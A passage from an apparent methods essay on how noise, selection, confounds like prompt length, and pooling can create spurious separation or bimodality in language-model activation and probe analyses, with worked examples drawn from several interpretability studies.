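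The results were worse when all candidates had the same number of clusters, which is closer to the case of a researcher who has already chosen two groups. The correlation was 0.71 for data with at most 25 dimensions, 0.27 for data with more, and 0.19 when clusters overlapped. Simpson and colleagues warn that their measures of agreement are less reliable in this setting. Still, residual streams have far more than 25 dimensions, and the groups in them often overlap.

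### Hallucinations with and without recalled knowledge

A silhouette score is most informative when compared with another score for the same model and layer, computed with the same distance and a similar partition, because the dimension and background variance are then about the same for both. A study of hallucinations, false answers that language models present as true, nearly meets these conditions.

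In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for facts about people, such as their father's name. They divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person in the question. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and recorded how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They called an error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. They then compared each kind of error with correct answers.

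| Errors compared with correct answers | Model | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | Llama | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unassociated | Mistral | 0.327 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Associated | Llama | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.69 |
| Associated | Mistral | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.63 |

The contrast between 0.3–0.4 and 0 is large and appears in both models, which supports the conclusion that errors made without recalled knowledge look different inside the model from correct answers. The zeros are harder to interpret, because a silhouette of 0 doesn't rule out that the activations contain information about associated errors. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.69 in Llama, equivalent to a d of 0.7, and in thousands of dimensions even a much larger d can give a silhouette of 0.

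The Davies–Bouldin index adds little here. For two clusters, it is the average distance of each cluster's points from their own centre, summed over both clusters and divided by the distance between the centres. Lower values are better, and there is no upper limit. Splitting a single normal curve in half gives 0.60, which is better than any value in the table. For two equally wide groups in high dimensions, the silhouette is about 1 − DB/√(DB² + 2), where DB is the Davies–Bouldin index. For the four values in the table, this formula gives silhouettes of 0.45, 0.37, 0.005 and 0.002, close to the reported ones, so the two columns are nearly the same measurement. Simpson and colleagues found no type of problem in their benchmark where they would prefer Davies–Bouldin to other indices.

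A difference in width may also explain part of the high silhouette score. At layer 25 of Llama, Cheang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated errors and 0.2 among correct answers, so the errors lie closer together. Width alone can raise the score. For example, if two groups in high dimensions have the same centre and the same number of points, but one has four times the total variance of the other, points in the tight group score 0.37 and points in the wide one −0.21, for an average of 0.08. Separate average scores for errors and correct answers would show how much the difference in width matters.

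The labels also split a continuous quantity at a threshold. Like the uncertainty labels in an earlier section, they can therefore make a gradual difference look like two kinds of error.

### A score that training raises directly

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the silhouette score to track training with CASAL, a method that teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, labeled the question "known" if at least seven were correct and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong, and dropped the rest. During training, the silhouette score for the known and unknown questions rose and the model hallucinated less. A curve fitted to the two quantities had an R² of 0.945.

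The comparison is fair in one respect, since it scores the same kind of partition at different points in training. But CASAL's only training objective is to move the activations of the two groups apart. It trains one layer to shift activations for unknown questions in one direction and those for known questions in the opposite direction, each by the difference between the group averages times a chosen strength. With a strength of 1, a layer that learned this perfectly would triple the gap between the averages without changing the spread within each group, which would raise a silhouette of 0.02 to about 0.15.

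The rising score therefore shows that the training met its objective. It isn't independent evidence that the model had a sharp boundary between known and unknown questions before training, and dropping the intermediate questions makes any boundary look sharper. The fall in hallucinations, which Yang and colleagues report as 30 to 40% on several sets of short questions, is stronger evidence because it is a change in the model's answers. The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

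### Two partitions of the same points

The most careful of the three designs compares the scores of two groupings of the same activations. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translated a set of queries into several languages and grouped the activations once by language and once by query. The language grouping should score higher if a layer organises its activations by language, and the query grouping should score higher if it organises them by meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language score was high in the early and late layers and low in between, while the query score showed the opposite pattern. The query score exceeded the language score by the most at layer 14 of 32. In six Qwen models, the corresponding layer was between 45% and 68% of the way through the network.

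Both scores at a layer use the same points and distances, so a change in total variance can't by itself favour one partition. But it is harder to score well on the query partition. With 100 queries in ten languages, the language partition has ten clusters of 100 points and the query partition has 100 clusters of ten. Since b is the distance to the nearest other cluster, each point has 99 other query clusters that could be close, but only nine other language clusters. This lowers the query score even if the activations reflect language and meaning equally strongly, so a difference of 0 doesn't mark the point where the two balance.

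One could correct for most of this by shuffling the points among the clusters, keeping the number and sizes of the clusters fixed, and subtracting the shuffled score from the original. The problem affects the choice of layer less, because the query partition has the same disadvantage at every layer.

Yang and colleagues also checked the layer without using the silhouette score. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activations at one layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it replied. With the classifier at layer 14, harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time on average across ten languages, compared with 24.7% for the original model. The rate rose as they moved the classifier towards either end of the network, and reached 8.0% at the final layer.

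## How much separation can noise and selection produce?

If a researcher uses the same inputs to choose a direction and to measure the separation along it, activations that are pure noise can show two clear peaks, a perfect AUC and a Cohen's d of 9. The effect can be very large because a residual stream has thousands of dimensions, while a study may have only a few hundred prompts.

### A direction fitted to noise

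Suppose activations have D independent dimensions, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. We randomly label n inputs "harmful" and n others "harmless". In each dimension, a group's average has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n. With 100 inputs per group, that difference is typically about 0.14 in either direction, which is negligible.

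The line between the averages combines these small differences across all dimensions, each with the sign that widens the gap. The gap along it is the length of the whole difference vector, which is about √(D × 2/n). The standard deviation within each group along this line is still about 1, because in normal data the deviations from a group's average are independent of the average itself. Hence

d ≈ √(2D/n).

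The table shows what this gives for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Inputs per group | d on the same inputs | AUC on the same inputs | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 |

Two peaks appear only when d is above 2, so noise produces them whenever D is greater than 2n. The dip test doesn't help, because the peaks really exist along this line. With 100 inputs per group, the dip is about 0.13, roughly four times the threshold for significance.

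Measuring d on held-out inputs reveals the problem. These inputs played no part in choosing the direction, so both groups have the same distribution along it and the true d is 0. With 100 held-out inputs per group, the measured d would typically be within 0.14 of zero.

A real difference between the groups can be almost invisible next to this noise. If the true averages are δ standard deviations apart, the squared length of the difference vector is about δ² + 2D/n. Therefore

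d on the same inputs ≈ √(δ² + 2D/n), and d on held-out inputs ≈ δ²/√(δ² + 2D/n).

With δ = 2 and 100 inputs per group, d is 9.3 on the inputs used to choose the direction, only slightly more than the 9.1 from noise alone. On held-out inputs it is 0.43, because noise tilts the chosen direction away from the true one. Held-out data therefore protects against false separation but can understate how well the best direction would separate the groups. In this simple model the product of the two values is δ², so reporting both would let readers estimate δ.

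Real activations have correlated dimensions with unequal variances. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the squared gap is about (2/n) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). The difference vector leans towards the high-variance directions, so the variance along it is about (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Dividing the first by the second gives

d² ≈ 2 × effective dimension / n,

with effective dimension as defined in the previous section. The noise is therefore smaller than D suggests, but it can still matter. In the self-harm study by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, noise alone would produce the lowest and highest d on X-Sensitive, 0.71 and 1.26, at effective dimensions of about 50 and 160. Their probes' AUCs on unseen posts show that the groups do differ. But without the effective dimension, or d on held-out posts, we can't tell how much of each reported d is real.

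### Probes can separate any labels

A linear probe can separate noise even better than the difference of averages does. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the two-way labellings of N points in D dimensions that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The count depends only on N and D if the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. For a probe with an adjustable cutoff, the share of labellings it can separate equals the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses give at most D heads. For four points in a plane, the probability that three tosses give at most two heads is 7/8, so a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings.

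If N is at most D + 1, a probe can separate 100% of labellings. A probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore separate 200 prompts perfectly, whatever their labels. With 8,000 inputs it can separate about 98.5% of labellings, with 8,194 exactly half, and with 8,400 about 1%. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines a classifier's capacity by the point where it can separate half of all labellings, which is at about twice as many inputs as dimensions.

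Two conditions can lower the count. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable if the points aren't in general position. No boundary can separate two identical activations with different labels, for instance. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) adds that if all points lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem applies with that subspace's dimension. But a low effective dimension doesn't by itself lower the count, since any direction with some variance counts in full. Activations with an effective dimension of 2 can still vary slightly in all 4,096 directions. With 100 inputs per group, noise then gives a d of only about 0.2 along the difference between the group averages, but a probe can separate the groups perfectly.

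In such data the histogram can look even more like a switch. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) describes "data piling", in which many points have exactly the same projection. Once the number of dimensions is at least the total number of points minus one, some directions project each group onto a single point. The maximal data piling direction puts these two points farthest apart. For noise in 4,096 dimensions with 100 inputs per group, the piles are 8.8 times the noise's standard deviation apart. AUC is 1, and d is infinite because the spread within each group is zero. New inputs form a single hump midway between the piles.

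A classifier's settings determine how close it comes to this extreme. Carmichael and Marron show that a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, points along the difference between the group averages if the groups are the same size and its tuning parameter C is small enough. With a large C and high-dimensional data, it points along a variant of the maximal data piling direction. The same labels and activations can therefore produce two humps or two spikes, depending on C.

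Piling would be more meaningful if it also occurred on new inputs. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies directions along which independent test data also fall onto two separate points as the number of dimensions grows. In that limit, such directions can classify test data perfectly, which no direction can do when the labels are random.

### Picking the best of many neurons

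Researchers can also find false separation without fitting a direction, by measuring many neurons and keeping the best. For a neuron unrelated to the grouping, d has a standard error of about √(2/n) with n inputs per group, which is 0.2 when n is 50. Among 100,000 independent neurons of this kind, the largest deviation is typically about 4.5 standard errors, so the best neuron has a d of about 0.9 and an AUC of about 0.74. Around ten neurons would have a d above 0.8, Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

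*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reuse circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, a population of neurons shows no overall change after some manipulation, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that started low now show an increase. Noise alone produces this pattern, because neurons with unusually low first measurements tend to have more typical second ones.

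Selection exaggerates real effects too. *Effect-Size Estimation Using Semiparametric Hierarchical Mixture Models in Disease-Association Studies* notes that the brain-scan locations with the strongest results generally have overestimated effects, and shrinks the estimates to compensate. Suppose the true values of d across 100,000 neurons are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each measured d has a standard error of 0.2. The best neuron would measure about 1.3, but we would expect only about half that on new inputs, because half the variance in the measured values is noise.

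Squared effect sizes are biased upward even without selection, because noise can't make them negative. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* repeatedly drew small samples from a larger dataset. In samples of 25, the share of variance explained averaged about 0.06 too high at each of five brain locations. That inflated the strongest effect 2.5-fold and a much weaker one 11.9-fold. Noise similarly adds a constant, 2D/n, to the squared d along a fitted direction.

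Combining selected neurons inflates the separation further. The 100 best of the 100,000 noise neurons each have a d of about 0.7, but adding them up with the right signs gives a d of about 7, because the gaps add fully while the independent noise partly cancels. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, won't reveal the problem if the neurons were selected using all the data, since that includes the test inputs. *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools* describes the same error in genetics, where researchers select genes on the full dataset and cross-validate only the final model. Each round of cross-validation has to repeat the selection using only its training inputs.

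Choosing a layer or a principal component is a milder form of selection. Suppose a researcher fits a direction at each of 32 layers, scores each on 100 held-out inputs per group and reports the best. If the layers were independent, noise would give a best d of about 0.3. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this figure is usually lower in practice. Principal components are computed without the labels, so a plot of the first two avoids this problem. But 200 prompts can yield up to 199 components, and the best of these would separate random labels with a d of about 0.4.

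Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, selected neurons by d to change a language model's personality. They compared activations for 1,000 pairs of texts showing high and low levels of a trait, such as neuroticism. They kept neurons whose d was above 0.8 in either direction and whose raw difference between averages was in the top 0.5%. They applied the method from layer 12 of a Llama model onward, because plots of principal components showed the two kinds of text separating there.

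With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of d is about 0.045, so the threshold of 0.8 is 18 standard errors from zero and chance is not a concern. More than 200 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would pass by chance if there were only 20 pairs.

The threshold is not very selective. At layer 12, between 21% and 40% of neurons pass it, depending on the trait, so the second criterion does most of the selecting. d only shows that a neuron responds differently to the two sets of texts. When thousands of neurons do so, few are likely to be specific to the trait, although Zheng and colleagues write that their selection picks out neurons "genuinely specific to personality". Accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell by an average of 10 percentage points when the selected neurons were changed to raise a trait, and by 5 when they were changed to lower it. An earlier method reduced accuracy more, but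 these drops still suggest that the neurons also serve other purposes.

### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Another circular test is to divide activations with a clustering algorithm and then check whether the clusters have different averages. They almost always do, because the algorithm put similar points together. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution, divided them into three clusters and compared two of these with a standard test. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test produced far too many false positives.

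Splitting the data does not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues clustered half of the points, assigned each remaining point to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only those remaining points, but the false positives remained. A one-dimensional example shows why. If k-means cuts the first half of a normal sample near its average, we label each new point by whether it lies above or below the cut. The two groups of new points then have a d of about 2.65, as in the earlier example of a normal curve cut in two, because their labels still depend on their own activations. Splitting the data works for choosing a direction, neuron or layer only because the labels then come from elsewhere, such as the content of the prompt.

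Selective inference instead corrects the p-value for the clustering. The corrected p-value is how often the two clusters' averages would be at least as far apart as observed, counting only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. To calculate it, Gao and colleagues move the clusters together or apart along the line between their averages and work out at which distances the algorithm still finds them. In one of their examples, the averages are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The corrected p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4 divided by the probability of a distance of at least 2.8. The ordinary test uses only the first probability, so its p-value is too small.

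*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to single features, which could be neurons. The basic version assumes independent points and normal noise with equal, known variance in every dimension. Residual streams clearly violate the equal-variance assumption, so the p-values could be wrong. The method also tests for a difference in averages, not for two peaks. A simpler option is to check whether the clusters predict something the clustering didn't use, such as whether the model goes on to refuse.

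### Tokens from one prompt are not separate evidence

Researchers often increase n by recording many tokens per prompt, but tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context. Suppose we randomly split 100 prompts into two groups of 50 and record 100 tokens from each prompt, and that half of the variance in each of the 4,096 dimensions is common to all tokens in a prompt. Noise then gives a d of 9.1, compared with 1.3 for 5,000 independent tokens per group. We would expect the same d of 9.1 from only about 99 independent inputs per group.

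Splitting the tokens at random into training and test sets doesn't help, because tokens from the same prompt end up on both sides. If we fit the direction on half of each prompt's tokens, d on the other half is still about 9, although the labels mean nothing. If we keep whole prompts together and test on new ones, d falls to 0.

Shared sources can also push results below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24% when a random split divided pairs between the training and test sets, and 56% when the split kept each pair in the same set.

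Allowing for repeated items from the same source matters more when each source supplies many items. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive cases concerned 63 different people, and allowing for the repeats hardly changed the confidence interval for AUC. In a study with hundreds of tokens per prompt, the same adjustment could change the interval a great deal.

### AUC pooled across folds

Cross-validation trains a separate probe for each test portion of the data. Some researchers then pool the test scores and compute a single AUC. This AUC compares scores from different probes, which may not be on the same scale.

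As an extreme case, suppose we have 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, and each fold is a single prompt. A probe that finds no signal might score each test prompt with the share of harmful prompts in the training data. That share is 9/19 (0.47) when we leave out a harmful prompt and 10/19 (0.53) when we leave out a harmless one. Every harmless prompt then scores above every harmful one, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

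Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found pooled AUCs below 0.3 on random data, even with ten folds. An AUC well below 0.5 may therefore come from pooling rather than from a reversed signal. The bias can also hide a weak real signal. Parker et al. recommend balancing the two groups across folds, computing AUC within each fold and averaging the results. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, do both in a study of eye movements, and keep all of a participant's trials in the same fold.

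### Three null distributions

A null distribution shows the scores to expect if the claimed effect is absent. Three are common in work on activations, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Null distribution | What stays the same | What a score above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and method | A chance match between labels and activations |
| Random directions | Activations and labels | That an arbitrary direction separates the groups as well |
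| Untrained networks | Inputs, labels and architecture | That the inputs and architecture are enough without training |

Shuffling the labels directly estimates the noise described so far, without knowing the effective dimension. The researcher has to shuffle whole prompts instead of tokens and repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the choice of layer, neuron and direction. A score above this null shows that the labels are associated with some difference in the activations, but the difference could come from something else, such as prompt length, which the next section covers.

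Shuffling labels only within groups can test whether a suspected confounder explains a separation. Mozaffari and Nadi used the spread of programmers' gaze over the screen to separate those who answered a question about a program correctly from those who didn't, with an AUC of 0.72. Most wrong answers were about one of the two programs. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, the AUC still averaged 0.71, so nearly all of the separation came from which program people had read.

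Random directions are a suitable comparison for a direction that comes from other data, but they are useless for one fitted to the same inputs. In the noise example with 100 inputs per group, random directions give values of d within a few tenths of zero, while the fitted direction reaches 9.

Yen used random directions to check whether a probe carries over from one task to another. The probe was trained to detect conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge, using questions whose passages contained a swapped answer. Yen then applied it to the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it split biographies with altered dates into separate claims. The instructions allowed the model to correct errors, so it sometimes restored the true year. The probe's AUC reached 0.94 for telling contradictory claims from legitimate ones, and 0.98 for telling 108 claims with the true year from 62 that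 copied the altered one.

Both values come from layer 28, the last one. For the second comparison, 95% of random directions at that layer had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. Sampling noise alone, with groups of this size and no difference between them, would give a range of about 0.41 to 0.59. The two kinds of claim must therefore differ along many directions, or along a few that dominate the variance. An AUC of 0.9 is then easy to get and is weak evidence of what the probe has learned. Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims reached at least 0.96 at every layer, even when the task was only to tell two versions of the biographies apart.

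Yen also corrected for having tested 21 layers, using the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20 and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, with corrected p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. No layer was significant when Yen drew the random directions to follow the covariance of the claims' activations, which favours high-variance directions. The probe's AUC at each layer hardly changed when the model produced the claims again. Any fixed direction, including a random one, would give similar results each time, so this stability isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

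Researchers can use untrained networks to check whether a result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. Several principal components still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on.

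The correlations may partly result from testing many components, since one in 20 will pass a 5% threshold by chance. The probe, however, probably succeeds because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because the link between words and labels is real.

Méloux and colleagues then compared the trained BERT with 20 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Every trained layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. Only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks at predicting parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5% level. BERT's advantage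 over the random networks on sentiment grew in its later layers, so training may have added information about sentiment that 20 comparisons were too few to confirm.

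## Can the choice of inputs or the analysis create the two peaks?

Two peaks can reappear on held-out data, be further apart than under any shuffle of the labels, and still come from how a researcher chose the inputs or processed the activations. Testing on held-out data helps rule out chance, but the new data shares any gap in the middle of the scale or difference in prompt length, and it passes through the same S-shaped curve if the probe ends in one. Researchers need to check for each of these causes separately.

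### Inputs from the two ends of a scale

Interpretability researchers often use contrast sets, which pair clear examples of a property with clear examples of its absence. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used texts with high and low levels of a personality trait. Clear examples make a direction easier to find, but they leave out the middle of the scale, so even a direction whose activation rises steadily with the property shows two peaks.

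Suppose a rater scores prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 10, and a prompt's projection is simply its score plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A researcher collects 100 prompts with scores from 0 to 2 and 100 with scores from 8 to 10, spread evenly within each range. The two groups average 1 and 9. The scores contribute 2²/12 = 0.33 to the variance within each group and the noise contributes 4, so the standard deviation is 2.08 and

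d = 8/2.08 = 3.84.

AUC is 0.997, and the histogram has two peaks with a 68% dip between them. If the prompts cover the whole scale evenly instead, activations along the same direction form a single broad hump centred on 5. Splitting that full set at a score of 5 gives a d of 2.03, so leaving out the prompts in the middle of the scale nearly doubles d without any change in the network.

Researchers can check for this by collecting prompts with scores between 2 and 8 and projecting them onto the direction found with the extremes. In this example, prompts with a score of 5 would on average fall exactly at the dip in the histogram. The number of peaks always depends on the mix of inputs, so researchers should report how they chose the inputs. Real traffic may contain few intermediate prompts, but then two peaks would reflect the traffic at least as much as the network.

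Researchers can also keep the original scores instead of reducing them to two labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) trained one probe to predict a continuous score for each text and another to predict its tier. For one of the five models, BGE-large, the predicted scores explained 79% of the variance in the actual ones. This is limited evidence that the predictions rise steadily with the actual scores, because an on-off signal that flips at the midpoint would explain 75% of the variance if the scores were spread evenly. A plot of predicted against actual scores would show whether the predictions rise steadily or jump.

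### Differences that come along with the label

The two sets of prompts may also differ in something other than the labeled property. The harmful prompts might be commands from a template and the harmless ones questions, or one set might be a translation. If the sets usually end in different tokens, activations at the last token will differ for that reason alone. If one set has longer prompts, its last tokens will also be at later positions.

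Even carefully matched sets of prompts can differ in length. JailbreakBench, a collection of test prompts, pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that the harmful prompts average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. Length alone, without any activation data, separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.654. For normally distributed groups, that AUC corresponds to a d of 0.56, which is a medium effect on Cohen's scale.

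An ordinary shuffle of the labels can't reveal this problem, because it breaks any link between the labels and length, topic or wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers to medical questions were correct. AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 across layers with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure, but AUC would show the same fall for a probe that used only length.

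### Shuffling labels among prompts of similar length

Length-matched permutation breaks the link between label and content but keeps the link between label and length. Suppose 20 of 100 short prompts and 80 of 100 long prompts are harmful. A probe that detects only whether a prompt is long has an AUC of 0.80. If we shuffle all 200 labels freely, its AUC averages 0.5 and almost never exceeds 0.6, so 0.80 looks highly significant. If we shuffle labels only within each length group, the number of harmful prompts in each group stays the same. The probe's AUC is then 0.80 after every shuffle, so the result is no longer significant.

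Zhang and colleagues applied this method to two guard models, classifiers that screen prompts for harm. They trained probes for harmful content on ordinary prompts and tested them on 19 altered versions of the same prompts. For each version, they computed the AUC at 64 combinations of layer and token position and kept the highest. They then sorted the prompts into ten groups by length, shuffled the labels within each group, and again kept the highest AUC. They repeated the shuffle 200 times and checked how often the highest AUC from shuffled labels matched the real one.

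With free shuffling, the probe passed on 17 of the 19 versions for one guard and 12 for the other. With length-matched shuffling, it passed on 6 and 7. Zhang and colleagues could check this improvement independently because the language models underlying the guards couldn't read some of the altered versions at all. If the guards can't read them either, at least 10 and 7 of the original passes were false. After length matching, 1 and 3 false passes remained, so length explained most of the false passes but not all.

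Researchers can match other properties in the same way. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed a small language model's token vectors and shuffled word categories only among tokens with similar frequency, length, vector size and formatting. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) trained probes to find the parts of proteins that line a pocket, and shuffled labels only within each protein. Shuffling them across proteins would also have redistributed pocket sizes between proteins and lowered the threshold the real probe had to beat.

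A group whose prompts all have the same label contributes nothing to a matched test. If every long prompt is harmful and every short one is harmless, no shuffle can separate the effect of harmfulness from that of length. The researcher then has to write long harmless prompts and short harmful ones, and check which property the projections vary with.

### How much can surface features explain?

Another approach is to train a second probe on surface features alone and compare it with the probe on activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used this comparison to look for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in a model's training data. A model's activations might differ between questions it was trained on and similar ones it wasn't, but a probe will also use any difference in topic or style.

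Braun's procedure starts with a reference set of unseen questions that readers could not distinguish from the suspect set. At each layer, a probe uses the activations to classify questions by set. A separate nuisance probe does the same using only properties of the text, including token counts, punctuation, short character sequences, the average of the initial token vectors and statistics from an unrelated language model. Excess separability is the accuracy of the activation probe minus that of the nuisance probe. If the activation probe reaches 70% and the nuisance probe 65%, the excess is 5 percentage points.

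Testing whether the excess is large was unreliable because adding nuisance features as controls made false positives more likely. In simulations without contamination, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With more features, the nuisance probe had to estimate more weights from the same number of questions, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the excess grew.

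Braun instead tests how the activation probe's accuracy changes across layers, using a weighted sum of the accuracies at each layer, with weights that add up to zero. The nuisance probe's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels. However, surface differences can become easier or harder to read in later layers. To measure this, Braun splits other reference questions by a surface feature and records how well probes separate the two halves at each layer. None of these questions is suspect, so the result serves as a placebo.

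The placebo split has to separate its two halves about as strongly as the real difference separates the real sets. Taking only the extremes of the surface feature would separate the halves too well, for the same reason as in the harmfulness example. Braun therefore searches for a split that matches the real sets at the embedding layer, before the model has done any computation. In one simulation, subtracting the placebo's layer profile cut false positives from 72% to 5%. The final step is to shuffle the labels repeatedly and refit the probe after each shuffle.

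On real models, the correction for surface differences was a very noisy estimate, and treating such an estimate as exact can produce a finding by itself. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty in the placebo. None of the audits showed contamination.

For a study of harm, the nuisance probe's accuracy is worth reporting even without the full procedure. If length and punctuation separate the groups as well as the activations do, the two peaks are weak evidence of anything beyond those surface features. Subtracting everything that the words predict can also remove some of the harm signal, because words are part of what makes a prompt harmful. Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a frozen computer process, test more directly whether the activations track harm or only wording.

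### Peaks that come from pooling

A histogram can also have two peaks because it combines several distributions with one peak each. Suppose 50 features have values centred on 0.3 and another 50 have values centred on 0.7, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pooled histogram has two peaks with a 73% dip between them, although each feature has only one. The two peaks reflect a difference between features and aren't evidence that any one feature's values form two groups.

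In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D shapes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the network's activations and ran about 848,000 ablations on 53,000 shapes. In each ablation, they removed one feature from a shape in steps of 5% and recorded the reconstruction error. They defined the transition point as the share of the feature they had removed when the error was halfway between its starting and final values.

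The transition points had two peaks when pooled over all features. Ablations with a large effect on the error had a single peak near 50%, so the two peaks came from ablations with a small effect. When Miao and colleagues plotted these low-impact ablations separately for each feature, each feature had one peak, which came early for some features and late for others.

They speculate that the network shifts interference between features onto the less important ones, which moves their transition points away from the centre. The separate plots are consistent with this but don't test it. A gradual transition can also have an off-centre transition point. For example, if the error grows with the square of the share removed, it reaches half its final value when 71% has been removed, and the mirror image of that curve reaches half at 29%.

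One can check whether pooling created the two peaks by plotting a separate histogram for each feature, neuron, layer, token position or model in the pool, as Miao and colleagues did. Subtracting each feature's average before pooling is quicker but less reliable. If features have two peaks but differ in how often their activations fall near each one, their averages lie at different distances from the peaks, so the subtraction blurs the peaks in the pooled histogram. Pooling can also hide peaks, because features with two peaks in different places can add up to one broad hump.

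Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a more informative case in *Structural Inference*. They study a small language model with three million parameters and measure susceptibility, which is not an activation. They slightly vary the weights of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and measure how the model's overall error varies together with its error on one particular token. Most of the histograms combine many different tokens, but some show a single token and a single head across many contexts.

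For the token "to" in scientific papers, one head's histogram had two well-separated peaks. Typical examples from one peak were the ordinary English word, while those from the other were part of the LaTeX command for an arrow. Another head had two peaks for the slash in Hacker News posts, one for web addresses and one for constructions like "either/or". The researchers found these distinctions by looking at the peaks, and hadn't built them into the data by labelling the uses beforehand.

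Because the token and the head are held fixed, the two peaks can't come from mixing different tokens or heads. They still depend on the texts. In a collection of company emails, the slash again had two peaks, but the negative one was closer to zero and much more common. The inputs also fall into two kinds with little between them, because "to" is either part of a command or it isn't. A head that responds gradually could therefore produce two peaks too, although the peaks are still evidence that the head's role differs between the two uses. Baker and colleagues report typical examples rather than counts. Labelling a random sample without seeing the susceptibilities would show how well the peaks match the two uses.

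### How a probability creates a second peak

Logistic regression can turn one hump into two peaks when it converts its weighted sum y, called a logit, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). This curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so it spreads out logits near 0 and crowds large positive ones near p = 1 and large negative ones near p = 0.

To find where the second peak appears, suppose the logits follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a variance of s². The density of the probabilities is the density of the logits divided by the slope of the curve, which is p(1 − p). Its logarithm is

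constant − y²/(2s²) − ln p − ln(1 − p).

As y increases, this changes at the rate

−y/s² − (1 − p) + p = tanh(y/2) − y/s²,

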